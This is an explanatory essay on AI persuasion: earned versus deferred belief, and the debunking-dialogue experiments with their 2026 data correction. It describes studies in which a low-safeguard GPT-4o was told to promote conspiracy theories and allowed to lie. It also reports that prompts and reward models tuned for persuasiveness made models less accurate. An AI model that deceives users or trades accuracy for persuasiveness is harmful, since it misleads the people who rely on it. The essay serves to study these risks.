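# When an AI argues people out of their beliefs: earned influence or a stronger channel for error?

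## What it means to earn a belief, and why AI advisers raise the question

AI persuasion is a change in people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour caused by the output of an AI system, most often in conversation with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to what a user types. The subject drew wide attention after Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that a chat of about eight minutes lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held. Whether such influence is welcome depends on an old distinction between coming to see that something is true and merely hearing that it is.

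Suppose Dana and Owen both think that NASA faked the moon landings. Dana thinks so because the flag in the film seems to wave where there is no wind. She tells a chatbot this, and it replies that a rod along the top edge held the flag out and that, with no air to slow it, the cloth kept swinging after the astronauts twisted the pole into the ground. She thinks it over, finds that the explanation fits what she saw, and gives up her belief. Owen just asks the chatbot whether the landings were real, reads "yes", and gives up his belief because in his experience the chatbot is usually right.

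Both now believe the same true thing and would give the same survey answer, but Dana is better able to defend her belief. If a friend brings up the flag, she has an answer, while Owen can only report what he read. If next year's chatbot gave the opposite verdict, Owen would have no argument against it. But Dana did not check that the rod existed, and if the friend moves on to the missing stars in the photographs, she is no better off than Owen.

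Dana's new belief is an earned belief, one that a person holds because of reasons they have weighed and could give themselves. Owen's is an imposed belief, because he holds it on a source's authority without having weighed the reasons for it. Repetition and pressure can also impose beliefs. "Imposed" sounds harsher than it should, since nobody forced Owen and he may have been quite sensible. He deferred, which means he believed something because a source said so, as everyone often does.

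### A verdict, a proof, a half-truth and a slogan

A doctor looks at a scan and tells her patient that the lump is harmless. He believes her without hearing her reasons, which he could not follow anyway, and few people would call him foolish. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the usual defence of such trust, known as the track-record argument. If a source is reliably more accurate than you are on a subject, mixing your own hunches into its verdict will tend to make you less accurate. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski goes further, holding that an authority's word should replace the believer's own reasons. Lange rejects that for AI systems and treats their output as one reason among others. He thinks users should still defer by default to a system with a proven record, but hold back if the system shows bias or recurring errors, if the question lies outside its tested domain,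 if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if they know something the system probably did not take into account.

A patient who asks questions like these before believing his doctor has done some weighing, but of whether to trust the doctor rather than of the evidence about the lump. His belief is slightly less imposed than Owen's and much less earned than Dana's. Most beliefs fall somewhere on a scale from imposed to earned.

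A belief based on a mathematical proof is close to the earned end. A student learns that there is no largest prime number because multiplying all the primes on any finite list and adding one gives a number with a prime factor that isn't on the list. Once she has followed the proof, she has good reason to believe it even if her teacher turns out to be a fraud. He has used rational persuasion, which means changing someone's mind by offering reasons and evidence that they can assess and reject. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) adds that the audience must be able to understand the reasons, a condition that matters a great deal for chatbots. Presenting the same proof in notation the student cannot read would be, in the paper's words, "manipulation masked as rational persuasion". Even a student who agrees with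 every line may be unable to reconstruct the proof an hour later, in which case she has earned less of her belief than it seemed.

Now a salesman tells a customer that someone so sharp will see at once what it means that the fund beat the market last year. The fund did beat the market, but he leaves out that it lost money in each of the nine years before. The customer has a true fact and is free to weigh it, but this is still manipulation, which means changing someone's mind by deceiving them or getting around their judgement. Philosophers do not agree on a tighter definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has trouble with some obvious case. The trickery account, for example, has trouble with nagging, which tricks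 nobody. The salesman fits that account best, since he offers what the philosopher Claudia Mills calls "bad reasons, disguised as good". The entry also allows that someone can manipulate with accurate information by choosing what to present.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them instead. El-Sayed and colleagues accept the distinction in theory but find it hard to sustain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise but also shames the client about his body. A chatbot that pairs good evidence with flattery would also mix persuasion with manipulation.

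Hearing a slogan a hundred times can make someone believe it without any argument. Repetition makes a sentence easier to take in, and people tend to mistake that ease for truth, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The listener ends up with an imposed belief, although he trusts no particular source and may not remember where he heard it. An advertiser who repeats the slogan to exploit this effect is manipulating him, but a belief can also be imposed without manipulation, as when neighbours repeat the slogan because they like how it sounds.

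None of these labels determines whether the belief is true. The doctor's patient may hold a true belief just by taking her word for it. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that sound reasons can also lead someone wrong. A good argument may convince a person to give a child a nutritious meal when that person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a harsher case in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They told a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost no safeguards to argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, and allowed it to lie. Average belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and participants rated the strength of the arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 when the same model argued against the theories.

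Some of those people presumably weighed what they read and could have repeated it to a friend. By the definition above, they earned a false belief, even though the researchers' instructions had set up a manipulation. Both can be true because "earned" and "imposed" describe the state of the believer, while "rational persuasion" and "manipulation" describe the conduct of the persuader. The persuader's conduct doesn't determine the believer's state, so a believer who looks only at her own reasons may not be able to tell whether she was manipulated.

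### The unearned-belief worry

The unearned-belief worry is the concern that people who adopt an AI adviser's views end up with beliefs, even true ones, whose grounds they do not grasp. As an argument it runs like this:

1. Many people consult a few AI systems.
2. They adopt the answers.
3. They cannot give the grounds for what they have adopted.
4. People become better believers by grasping why things are so, and a larger stock of true opinions does not make up for the lack of this.
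5. So even an improvement in what people believe, if it comes from these systems, is not an improvement in them as believers.

There is little dispute that many people consult AI. Costello, Pelrine and their co-authors describe the share of humanity that uses generative AI to find and evaluate information as already substantial and growing fast. It is less certain that users adopt the answers. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, think that people treat chatbot text as an epistemic authority, a source they presume knows better than they do. They cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click the link to check them. This doesn't show that the rest believed the summaries, because they may not have believed them or may not have cared. The paper is also conceptual and reports no experiment of its own, and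 Lack and colleagues call part of the case for growing deference anecdotal.

Their comparison with a washing machine is more useful. If the machine always underestimates how long a cycle will take, its owner finds out every time and learns to discount the display. A person who asks a chatbot about a historical event or a drug may never find out whether the answer was wrong, and so has little basis for judging how far to trust it. Lange adds that AI systems lack the signs, such as hesitation or self-doubt, that help people notice when a human expert has reached the limits of their knowledge.

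Lange uses a medical example to support the claim that users cannot give the grounds for their beliefs. A doctor sets aside her own reasoning and defers to a diagnostic system that gives a verdict without explanation. Lange says this leaves her with "epistemic dependence without epistemic understanding". She may diagnose the patient's illness better than before but understand it less.

Someone who cares only about accuracy will object to the fourth premise, because if the chatbot is reliable, nothing seems wrong with Owen's position. Philosophers have argued most forcefully that accuracy is not enough in the case of moral beliefs that people accept on another's word. But Owen's position also has drawbacks for accuracy. He is right only as long as his source is, and he cannot notice when it goes wrong or apply what he has learned to a new question. So even a reader who sees no value in understanding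 for its own sake has some reason to prefer Dana's position, though how much depends on how reliable the source is and how often the person will need to go beyond it.

The dialogue experiments bear on the claim that users cannot give the grounds. In a debunking dialogue, researchers instruct a model to argue against a conspiracy theory and to answer the participant's own reasons for believing it. The participant therefore gets paragraphs of reasons, whereas Lange's doctor gets only a verdict. If participants change their minds because of those reasons, they are in Dana's position and the worry does not apply to them. If they change their minds because the model wrote fluently and sounded confident, they are in Owen's position, except that they had more to read.

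### How to read a belief-change experiment

Many later experiments build on the design of the 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and a model condensed the theory into a short statement. This statement is the focal belief, the one the conversation is about. Participants rated it from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). In the first study, the researchers then randomly assigned 60% of them to three rounds of dialogue about the theory and 40% to a similar chat on a neutral topic. Afterwards, everyone rated the statement again.

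Researchers assign people to conversations at random because those who choose to argue with a chatbot about their beliefs are probably more open to changing them than those who do not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and stubbornness, so any later difference between them beyond what chance would produce must come from the conversations.

The control conversation also helps account for ratings that change without any persuasion. The researchers kept only people who had started above 50, and some of them will have given a slightly higher rating than they would on another day, so their ratings would tend to fall when they were asked again. This drift was small, as belief in the control group fell by 1.04% in the first study and 2.94% in the second. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes later experiments by an overlapping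 team in which the control group discussed whether cats or dogs make better companions. Another group read a sheet of 15 facts with citations, which lets the researchers separate the effect of the facts from that of the conversation. However, the chat about pets doesn't control for the temptation to give the answer that the experimenters seem to want, because only people in the debunking dialogue have just read that their belief is mistaken.

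In the 2026 experiments with GPT-4o, people in the debunking group began at 55 on average and fell by 12.1 points, or 22% of their starting level. The same drop would be about 13% for a group that started at 90 and about 40% for one that started at 30. Percentages are therefore a poor guide to which conversation worked better when studies have different starting levels, and points are safer.

In the first study of 2024, the treated group's belief in the theory fell by 21.43%, and the gap to the control group was 16.8 points. Neither figure measures how many people gave up the belief. The share who ended below the midpoint of the scale was 27.4%, against 2.4% of the control group. The rest still leaned towards the theory or were undecided, many of them with less confidence than before. To illustrate the size of such changes, Simon uses a shift of about 10 points, the average in a British study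 of political attitudes with more than 42,000 participants. He compares it to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

The exact figures from 2024 warrant caution because *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper after its authors found inconsistencies in their dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) posted a correction in *Data from*, the study's public archive. The correction reduces the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 and leaves the average drop at about 20%.

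A rating from 0 to 100 measures confidence. Dana and Owen might both go from 80 to 10, and nobody could tell from the numbers which of them had weighed the arguments. Random assignment shows that the conversation caused the change, but not what about the conversation caused it. To find out, researchers have to vary something else, such as whether the replies contain facts or who the participant thinks is speaking, or ask people to explain why they changed their minds.

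That gap leaves room for three views of the same results. The most hopeful is that a model that answers a person's own reasons with evidence earns its influence much as a good teacher does, and the resulting belief is the person's own. Others think skill in argument can support any conclusion, so a model that argues better spreads its errors along with its truths. Still others doubt that weighing the argument makes much difference, because a person who cannot check whether there was a rod in the flag has taken the argument on trust and so has still deferred to the model.

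## The view that reasoned dialogue earns its influence

The hopeful view rests on a result that many psychologists did not expect. They had mostly explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs those beliefs meet, such as the need to see a frightening event as less random. On that account, evidence against a theory should do little to change a believer's mind. Costello and colleagues suspected instead that believers had never met a good enough argument. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the relatives who argue with them. Two people may also believe the same theory because of quite different evidence, so a standard rebuttal can fail to address either person's reasons. A language model has been trained on a great deal of material about most famous theories, and it can respond to whatever a particular person brings up.

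### The conversations of 2024

The first study began with 1,055 Americans. About a fifth said they believed no conspiracy theory, or described something that wasn't one. The researchers left these people out of the analysis, along with a few who rated their theory below 50 and a few whose theory the model had summarised wrongly.

The model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, received the theory, the participant's reasons and their rating, with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the participant to give the theory up. The participant's written reasons were the first message of the conversation, so the model had to respond to them in its first reply. It could not search the web and relied on what it had learned in training.

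Suppose a participant writes that explosives must have brought down the Twin Towers because burning jet fuel cannot melt steel. The model can agree that jet fuel cannot melt steel and explain that steel loses much of its strength at far lower temperatures. If the participant answers that a third building fell although no plane hit it, the next reply has to address that building. A leaflet about the attacks might cover both points or neither, and most of it would be about things this participant never doubted.

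People in the control group talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. The results did not differ noticeably between these topics, so the researchers pooled them.

The second study was larger, with 2,286 Americans, and fixed some weaknesses in the first. Participants in the first study had rated 15 famous conspiracy theories before naming their own, which may have influenced their choice, so the researchers dropped the list. They also disabled copying and pasting in case participants were using chatbots to write their answers.

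### The correction of 2026

*Science* published the paper in September 2024, and the journal's publisher gave it a prize in February 2026. Later that year, the journal issued an expression of concern, which warns readers about possible problems in a paper without withdrawing it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors had found two faults. The published analysis code did not exclude participants by the rules the article described, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Readers would have struggled to reproduce certain figures from the public data.

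The authors sent *Science* a new analysis of the raw data and reported that its results matched the old ones in direction, statistical significance and size. Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change. The journal was still evaluating the authors' assessment when the notice appeared.

On 29 September 2026, Costello and colleagues posted the corrected data. Applying the screening rules consistently left 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. The main analyses cover the 2,044 of them who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. They call the new tables final and mention replacement supplementary materials for the article. Their notes record no decision by *Science*, so it is unclear whether the journal has closed the matter.

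The correction probably did not change the size of the effect by much. If it only removed 146 of the original 2,190 people, they would have to differ from everyone else by about 30 points on average to move the overall result by 2 points. Spliced rows can distort a result in other ways, so the reanalysis from raw data matters more than this arithmetic. The notes to the corrected archive give the average fall, still about 20%, but not the change in points for each study. The point figures and breakdowns that follow are therefore those published in 2024, and small differences between them should carry little weight.

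### How far people moved

In the first study, the gap between the treated and control groups was 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, it was 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 14.7). When the researchers repeated the experiment with a survey company whose respondents tend to pay less attention, the gap was 11 points.

Participants rated a summary that the model had written, so they might have been doubting its wording rather than the theory. To check this, the researchers looked at 303 people whose own theory closely resembled one on the list of 15. The conversation still lowered their belief in the list's version, which the model had not written, by 12 points.

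The effect was smaller among the most committed believers. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by 5.8 points, less than half the average in either study. The interval around that estimate ran from 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect could be close to zero. Among those who believed almost every theory on the list, belief fell by 9.1 points. Belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election fell by 10.6 points and belief in theories about Covid-19 by 11.8, although both subjects divide Americans along party lines.

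The hopeful view gets further support from people who barely trust AI. The researchers estimated that participants with minimal trust in AI typically moved by about 10 points. Someone in Owen's position needs to trust the chatbot, but these participants changed their minds with little or no trust in AI. People who trusted AI more also moved further, though, so trust may explain part of the effect.

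The conversations also lowered belief in conspiracy theories that participants had not discussed. Across the list of 15 theories, average belief fell by 3.1 points in the treated group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Among theories that participants believed at the start, it fell by 9.4 points in the treated group and 3.3 in the control group. Costello and colleagues take this as a sign that people had thought hard about the arguments, but it supports the hopeful view less than they suggest. If someone who discussed only the moon landings now doubts that Princess Diana was murdered, her doubt does not rest on evidence about the crash. She may have seen that a suspicious coincidence had an ordinary explanation and now expect the same elsewhere, which would be a reason of sorts, or she may have come away feeling that conspiracy theories are a bit disreputable.

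The view also requires the reasons to be good. The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims in sample conversations covering the 11 main kinds of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 of them (99.2%) true, one misleading and none false, and found no liberal or conservative bias. This is a good score, though it comes from a small sample of the conversations. It also doesn't rule out paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, as the salesman did when he mentioned only the fund's one good year. To rule that out, the fact-checker would have had to look for what the model omitted.

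### Antisemitism, elections and shootings in the news

Antisemitic conspiracy theories look like a harder case, since they are centuries old and often go together with dislike of Jews. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories, for example that powerful Jewish families secretly steer world events. Some discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk it. Others talked to the model about working from home. A third group only read a statement, with no supporting argument, that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

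Belief fell by 13.1 points more in the debunking group than among those who had talked about working from home, and by 9.3 points more than among those who had read the warning. So the bare warning accounted for about 4 points of the drop, and the conversation for the other 9. This comparison comes closer than anything else in these studies to separating imposed from earned change, because the warning gave people a verdict and some pressure but no reasons to weigh. Still, the 9 points are better read as an upper limit on earned change, because several paragraphs of confident, well-organised text may carry more authority than a one-line warning, even for a reader who skips the reasoning.

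The results for the warning also weaken the worry that people in the earlier experiments lowered their ratings to please the researchers. People who read the warning knew just as well which answer the researchers would prefer, but their ratings hardly changed. This doesn't remove the worry completely, because someone who has spent several minutes arguing may feel more pressure to concede something at the end.

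Rabb and colleagues also found that believers in the same theory often give different arguments for it. Of the claims participants made in support of the Great Replacement, the theory that someone is deliberately replacing white Christians with other groups, 60% were each made by only one participant. A pamphlet that answered only the most popular arguments would have missed most of these claims.

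On average, the conversations did not change how favourably participants saw Jews. But among the 266 who began with an unfavourable view, ratings rose by 7.3 points compared with the control group, even though the model's task was only to correct a factual belief. The debunking worked less well on people with the most conspiratorial and antisemitic views.

*Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, applies the method to election denial and reports that conversations tailored to a person's beliefs reduced inaccurate ones. The original experiments found a 10.6-point fall for the 2020 election, which gives a rough idea of how large an effect such a conversation can have.

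All these theories are old enough that a model's training data may include rebuttals of them. The researchers therefore tested beliefs about events only days old, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some Democrats thought the attempt on Trump was staged, while some Republicans suspected an inside job. Across the two experiments, 1,514 people who held such beliefs either discussed them with a Google model for at least five rounds, read a fact sheet or chatted about pets. New Atlas reports that the debunking conversations lowered belief by around 7 points compared with the control group and were roughly five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. That would put the fact sheet's effect at little more than a point.

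Seven points is about half of what the conversations achieved with older theories. One would expect a smaller effect if evidence drives it, because little evidence is available days after a shooting. When little was known, the model spent more of the conversation on the danger of jumping to conclusions and the weakness of the participant's own evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, an earlier account of the Trump experiment, attributes the result to critical thinking and caution as well as factual rebuttal. A person can earn a belief this way too. If someone is 80% sure of a plot because of one blurry video, and then realizes that the video shows very little, she has a reason to be less sure even though nobody has told her what happened.

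David Rand is an author of every study described so far, so independent replication matters. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the effect in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a reduction for theories about health in the Netherlands and Germany. At least three separate groups of researchers have now found the basic effect, and it has appeared with models from three companies. Even without the 2024 paper, there would be good reason to think that these conversations lower belief.

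### Why this might count as earning it

Costello and colleagues conclude that people are generally willing to revise their beliefs when they meet compelling evidence. When the paper won its prize, Costello called the results a cause for optimism about people's willingness "to update their beliefs when shown good arguments", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. If he is right, it seems to follow that an AI system can influence people in a respectable way.

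The conversations fit the definition of rational persuasion well. Participants said what had convinced them, and the model responded to those reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues require that the audience be able to understand the reasons they are given. The model's replies were usually long, but it was instructed to use simple language, which partly meets this condition. Dissatisfied participants could say so and get an answer. One participant, who had believed in the Illuminati, said it was "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense".

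Many people also resisted the model's arguments. Most participants in the first study still rated their theory at 50 or above after the conversation. The researchers also opened a public version at DebunkBot.com. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) found that 61% of visitors who left ratings there became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. These figures cannot confirm the experiment's results, because the visitors were self-selected, most were Democrats with a university education, and there was no control group. They do suggest that people can read the model's best arguments without being persuaded, which would be odd if it could bypass their judgement.

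It is harder to tell how much the visitors weighed the arguments. Most of the model's messages on the website were over 400 words long, while most of the visitors' were under 50. Many visitors wrote little more than "ok", "i agree" or "no, i dont believe you". Someone who types "ok" may have followed every step and found nothing to object to, or may have skimmed to the end. Dana and Owen might well both have typed "ok" after reading about the rod in the flag.

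Costello and colleagues think that most participants were more like Dana. Psychologists distinguish a central route to persuasion, in which people think about a message's content, from a peripheral route, in which they respond to surface cues such as the speaker's status. Change by the central route usually lasts longer, so Costello and colleagues treat the persistence of the effect as a sign that participants had taken in the arguments. They admit that each conversation mixed argument with social cues and that they could not observe the psychological process. *Just the facts* and *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) test the explanation more directly by varying what the model does and whom participants think they are talking to.

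### An advocate with its orders

The researchers decided which side the model would take before any participant used it. Dollman quotes the website's instructions to the model, which tell it to persuade users to stop believing in "the epistemically fraught belief that", followed by a blank that software fills with whatever theory the user has named. Unlike a good teacher, who may discover that a student is right and say so, the model was instructed to win the argument.

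Dollman tried the model on the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Informed people disagree about that theory, but the model's instructions treat it the same way as the flat-Earth theory. He found the model a little evasive when he pressed it for particulars. It made its best point only late in the conversation, after he asked for the single most damaging piece of evidence against the theory. If reasoning with someone means that either side might have to give way, he and the model were not quite reasoning with each other.

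The usual reply is that an advocate's argument can still be sound. A defence lawyer is paid to argue that her client is innocent, and would argue it even if he were guilty. But if she produces security footage of him in another city at the time of the crime, that footage shows he is innocent whether or not she was paid.

Bayes' rule, which tells us how far a piece of evidence should change a degree of belief, makes it easier to see what this reply gets right. In terms of odds it says:

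odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The model has been instructed to argue against the theory, so it will do so with probability 1 whether the theory is true or false. The mere fact that it argues against the theory therefore leaves the odds that the theory is true unchanged. A participant who thinks "even the AI says it's false" and lowers her rating is responding to something that carries no information about whether it is.

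The model might mention that laboratories in several countries have studied the rocks the astronauts brought back. Suppose such studies are ten times as likely if the landings were real as if NASA faked them. Someone who was 80% sure of a hoax, which is odds of 4 to 1, should then lower those odds to 4 to 10, or about 29%. This holds whatever the model was instructed to argue, provided she has good grounds to accept that the laboratories did study the rocks. The model's fixed conclusion therefore destroys Owen's case for deferring to it, but leaves Dana's case for weighing its evidence mostly intact.

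Her remaining difficulty is selective evidence. The lawyer shows the jury the footage that helps her client and leaves out the rest. A capable researcher told to find ten facts against a claim can usually find them, even if the claim is true, so those facts should move us less than ten that turned up in an open-minded search. In court, a prosecutor supplies what the defence leaves out. In a debunking dialogue, the participant has to do this, with little time and usually less knowledge than the model. This hardly matters for the moon landings, where the evidence is so one-sided that an honest search would produce much the same facts, but it matters a good deal for the laboratory theory. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how one-sided the evidence was to begin with, which varied with the theory each participant brought to the conversation.

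About 1.2% of participants happened to name a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. The model was still instructed to talk them out of it, but their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points, though with so few people the interval ran from a fall of 39 to a rise of 52. The difference from the other theories was statistically significant, which suggests that it takes more than an instruction to talk people out of a belief. These figures don't show whether the participants saw through a weak case or the model argued less forcefully. They also cannot outweigh the later experiments in which a model with few safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories.

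The reply is harder to defend for recent events. When the model argued against theories about the Kirk shooting, investigators themselves knew little, and the model would have argued the same way against a theory that later proved correct. Its advice to be cautious was probably good for most people who were sure of a plot within days. The same advice would have been just as good for anyone who was sure there was no plot, but the model was not instructed to give it to them.

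One remedy would be to tell people that the AI has been instructed to change their minds. Participants in 2024 knew that they were talking to an AI, but that did not mean they knew about the instruction. Visitors to the website at least learn that they are about to talk to a "debunking bot". Rabb and colleagues suggest disclosing the model's goals and instructions, mainly so that people do not mistake the debunking for part of the conspiracy. Disclosure would also improve the experiment. People who know that the model has to argue against them have no reason to treat its conclusion as evidence, so if they still changed their minds about as much, it would be much easier to believe that the arguments had persuaded them.

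### Robbie Sutton's objection

The psychologist Robbie Sutton doubts that the results overturn the older explanation of conspiracy beliefs. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, he compares a conspiracy theory to junk food: "You eat it, but you're still hungry." Someone who took up a theory because the world felt out of control may give it up in eight minutes but will probably still feel that way about the world.

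Belief in the 15 other theories went down, which counts against the idea that people argued out of one conspiracy theory will look for another to meet the same need. But most participants had made up their minds about these theories years ago, and someone who needed a new theory might not choose an old one, such as a theory about the death of Princess Diana. New events are a better test. After the second attempt on Trump's life, two months after the first, people who had talked to the debunking model had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about the second attempt would be hidden from the public, compared with those who had not. A similar follow-up after the Kirk experiment was less conclusive.

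Sutton could also be right about the hunger without the hopeful view being wrong. Whether a belief is earned depends on a person's current reasons for holding it, and someone can have excellent reasons to believe the moon landings happened while still wishing that someone were in charge of the world. That person may be more likely to return to the conspiracy theory than someone without the wish. To find out, researchers would have to measure both the wish and the belief, then track who returns to the theory.

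Most participants still believed the theory after the conversation. Only about a quarter of the treated group in the first study of 2024 ended up below the midpoint. In the antisemitism study, average belief in the debunking group fell from about 82 to 67, still well above the midpoint. If the model's arguments were as good as the fact-checker's ratings suggest, one possible reason they did not persuade more people is stubbornness. Another is that people rarely believe something for one reason alone, and three rounds with someone who doubts the moon landing may deal with the flag and never get to the missing stars. A participant who drops from 82 to 67 because the model rebutted one of her reasons but did not address the others is responding roughly as someone who weighs evidence should. The averages do not distinguish her from a participant who lowered her rating by 15 points to be polite.

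## The view that skilled argument spreads errors further

In the debunking experiments, researchers had the model argue against beliefs that were nearly always false, so the better it argued, the closer people came to the truth. On policy questions or in an election, nobody can pick the right side for the model beforehand, and whoever writes its instructions may only want to win. People who hold this view can accept the hopeful view's main finding, that evidence changes minds. They worry that a language model can produce as much apparent evidence as anyone asks for, and that some of it will be false.

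Many of the same researchers supplied the data for both views. The strongest support for the worry comes from two December 2025 studies, one on policy and one on elections. Rand is a senior author of both, and Costello and Pennycook worked on the elections study.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports three experiments with British adults. The design resembled that of the debunking experiments, but participants rated a political statement, and all except a control group then talked to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. There were 707 positions, balanced between left and right. If the position was that the government should cap rents, someone who first rated it 30 might talk to the model for nine minutes, the average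 length, and then rate it about 40. This is the British study whose average effect Simon compared to becoming lukewarm about beer.

The paper's figure of 76,977 participants counts many people more than once, because they took part in more than one experiment. Account records from Prolific, the recruitment company, show 42,357 different people, which is still about 20 times the number in the corrected analyses of the 2024 conspiracy study.

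The researchers had enough conversations to vary several things at once and see which made a model more persuasive. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training adding about 1.6 points to a model's effect.

Post-training, the further training that shapes how a language model behaves after it has learned to predict text, often mattered more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried two ways of using it to make models more persuasive. They trained some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this made almost no difference. They also trained a separate model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the person reading it. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and participants saw only the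 one the reward model rated most persuasive.

The reward model added 2.3 points to the average effect of the freely available Llama models, which was 7.3 points without it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that the smallest Llama model they tested with the reward model rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or beating a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The greatest gain from post-training in the study was 51%. Commercial models, already heavily post-trained by their developers, gained well under a point on average. But the developers' own changes could matter a great deal. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, and outsiders do not know what OpenAI changed in between.

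The researchers also varied the prompt, the written instructions a model receives before the conversation. In the plain prompt, they instructed the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they instructed it to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views at length before arguing, a technique known as deep canvassing. The most effective prompt, an instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the plain prompt's 8.3. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain prompt.

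Personalisation made little difference, adding 0.43 points on average, although it has worried commentators since the reports about the consultancy Cambridge Analytica and the votes of 2016. In the personalised conditions, the model received the participant's opening rating and written reasons, and in some experiments also their age, gender, party and other details. The comparison doesn't test the hopeful view's claim that much of the persuasion comes from the model answering each person's own reasons, because people in the other conditions could also type their reasons into the chat and get an answer.

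Comparing a conversation with a written message is more informative. People who read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved by 6.9 points, and people who talked to the same model moved 3.6 points further. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller American studies in which neither tailored nor interactive messages clearly beat a generic one. Conversation probably makes AI more persuasive, but it is hard to say by how much.

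### More claims, fewer of them accurate

The most persuasive models and prompts produced more claims that someone could check. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues call the number of such claims information density. With the facts prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 of them per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

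The researchers estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between their conditions, or about half of the variation that the factors they varied could explain. Among the commercial models, the figure was 75%. These percentages describe differences between experimental conditions, such as different pairings of model and prompt. They don't measure how far the number of claims explains why one participant changed her mind and another did not. The researchers assigned prompts at random, but not the number of claims. A model told to present facts may also write in a more organised or confident way, and this could be part of what persuades people.

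The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 claims and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, a lenient standard, and 81% of claims met it. Two professional fact-checkers examined 198 of the messages, and their ratings agreed closely with the AI's (a correlation of 0.84).

The average conceals a pattern. Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

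| Comparison | Persuasion | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), facts prompt vs other prompts | higher | 62% vs 78% |
| GPT-4.5 in the second experiment, facts prompt vs other prompts | higher | 56% vs 70% |
| GPT-4.5 in the third experiment, facts prompt vs other prompts | higher | 72% vs 82% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version vs August 2024 version | 3.5 points higher | 12.5 points lower |
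| Llama models, with vs without the reward model | 2.3 points higher | 2.2 points lower |
| Llama models, with vs without training on persuasive conversations | no significant difference | 4.9 points higher |

Participants read more inaccurate claims than the fall in accuracy alone would produce, because the total number of claims also rises. At 25 claims and 62% accuracy, a conversation with GPT-4o contains about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones. At 10 claims and 78% accuracy, it contains about 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones. The facts prompt roughly doubled the number of accurate claims and multiplied the number of inaccurate ones by more than four.

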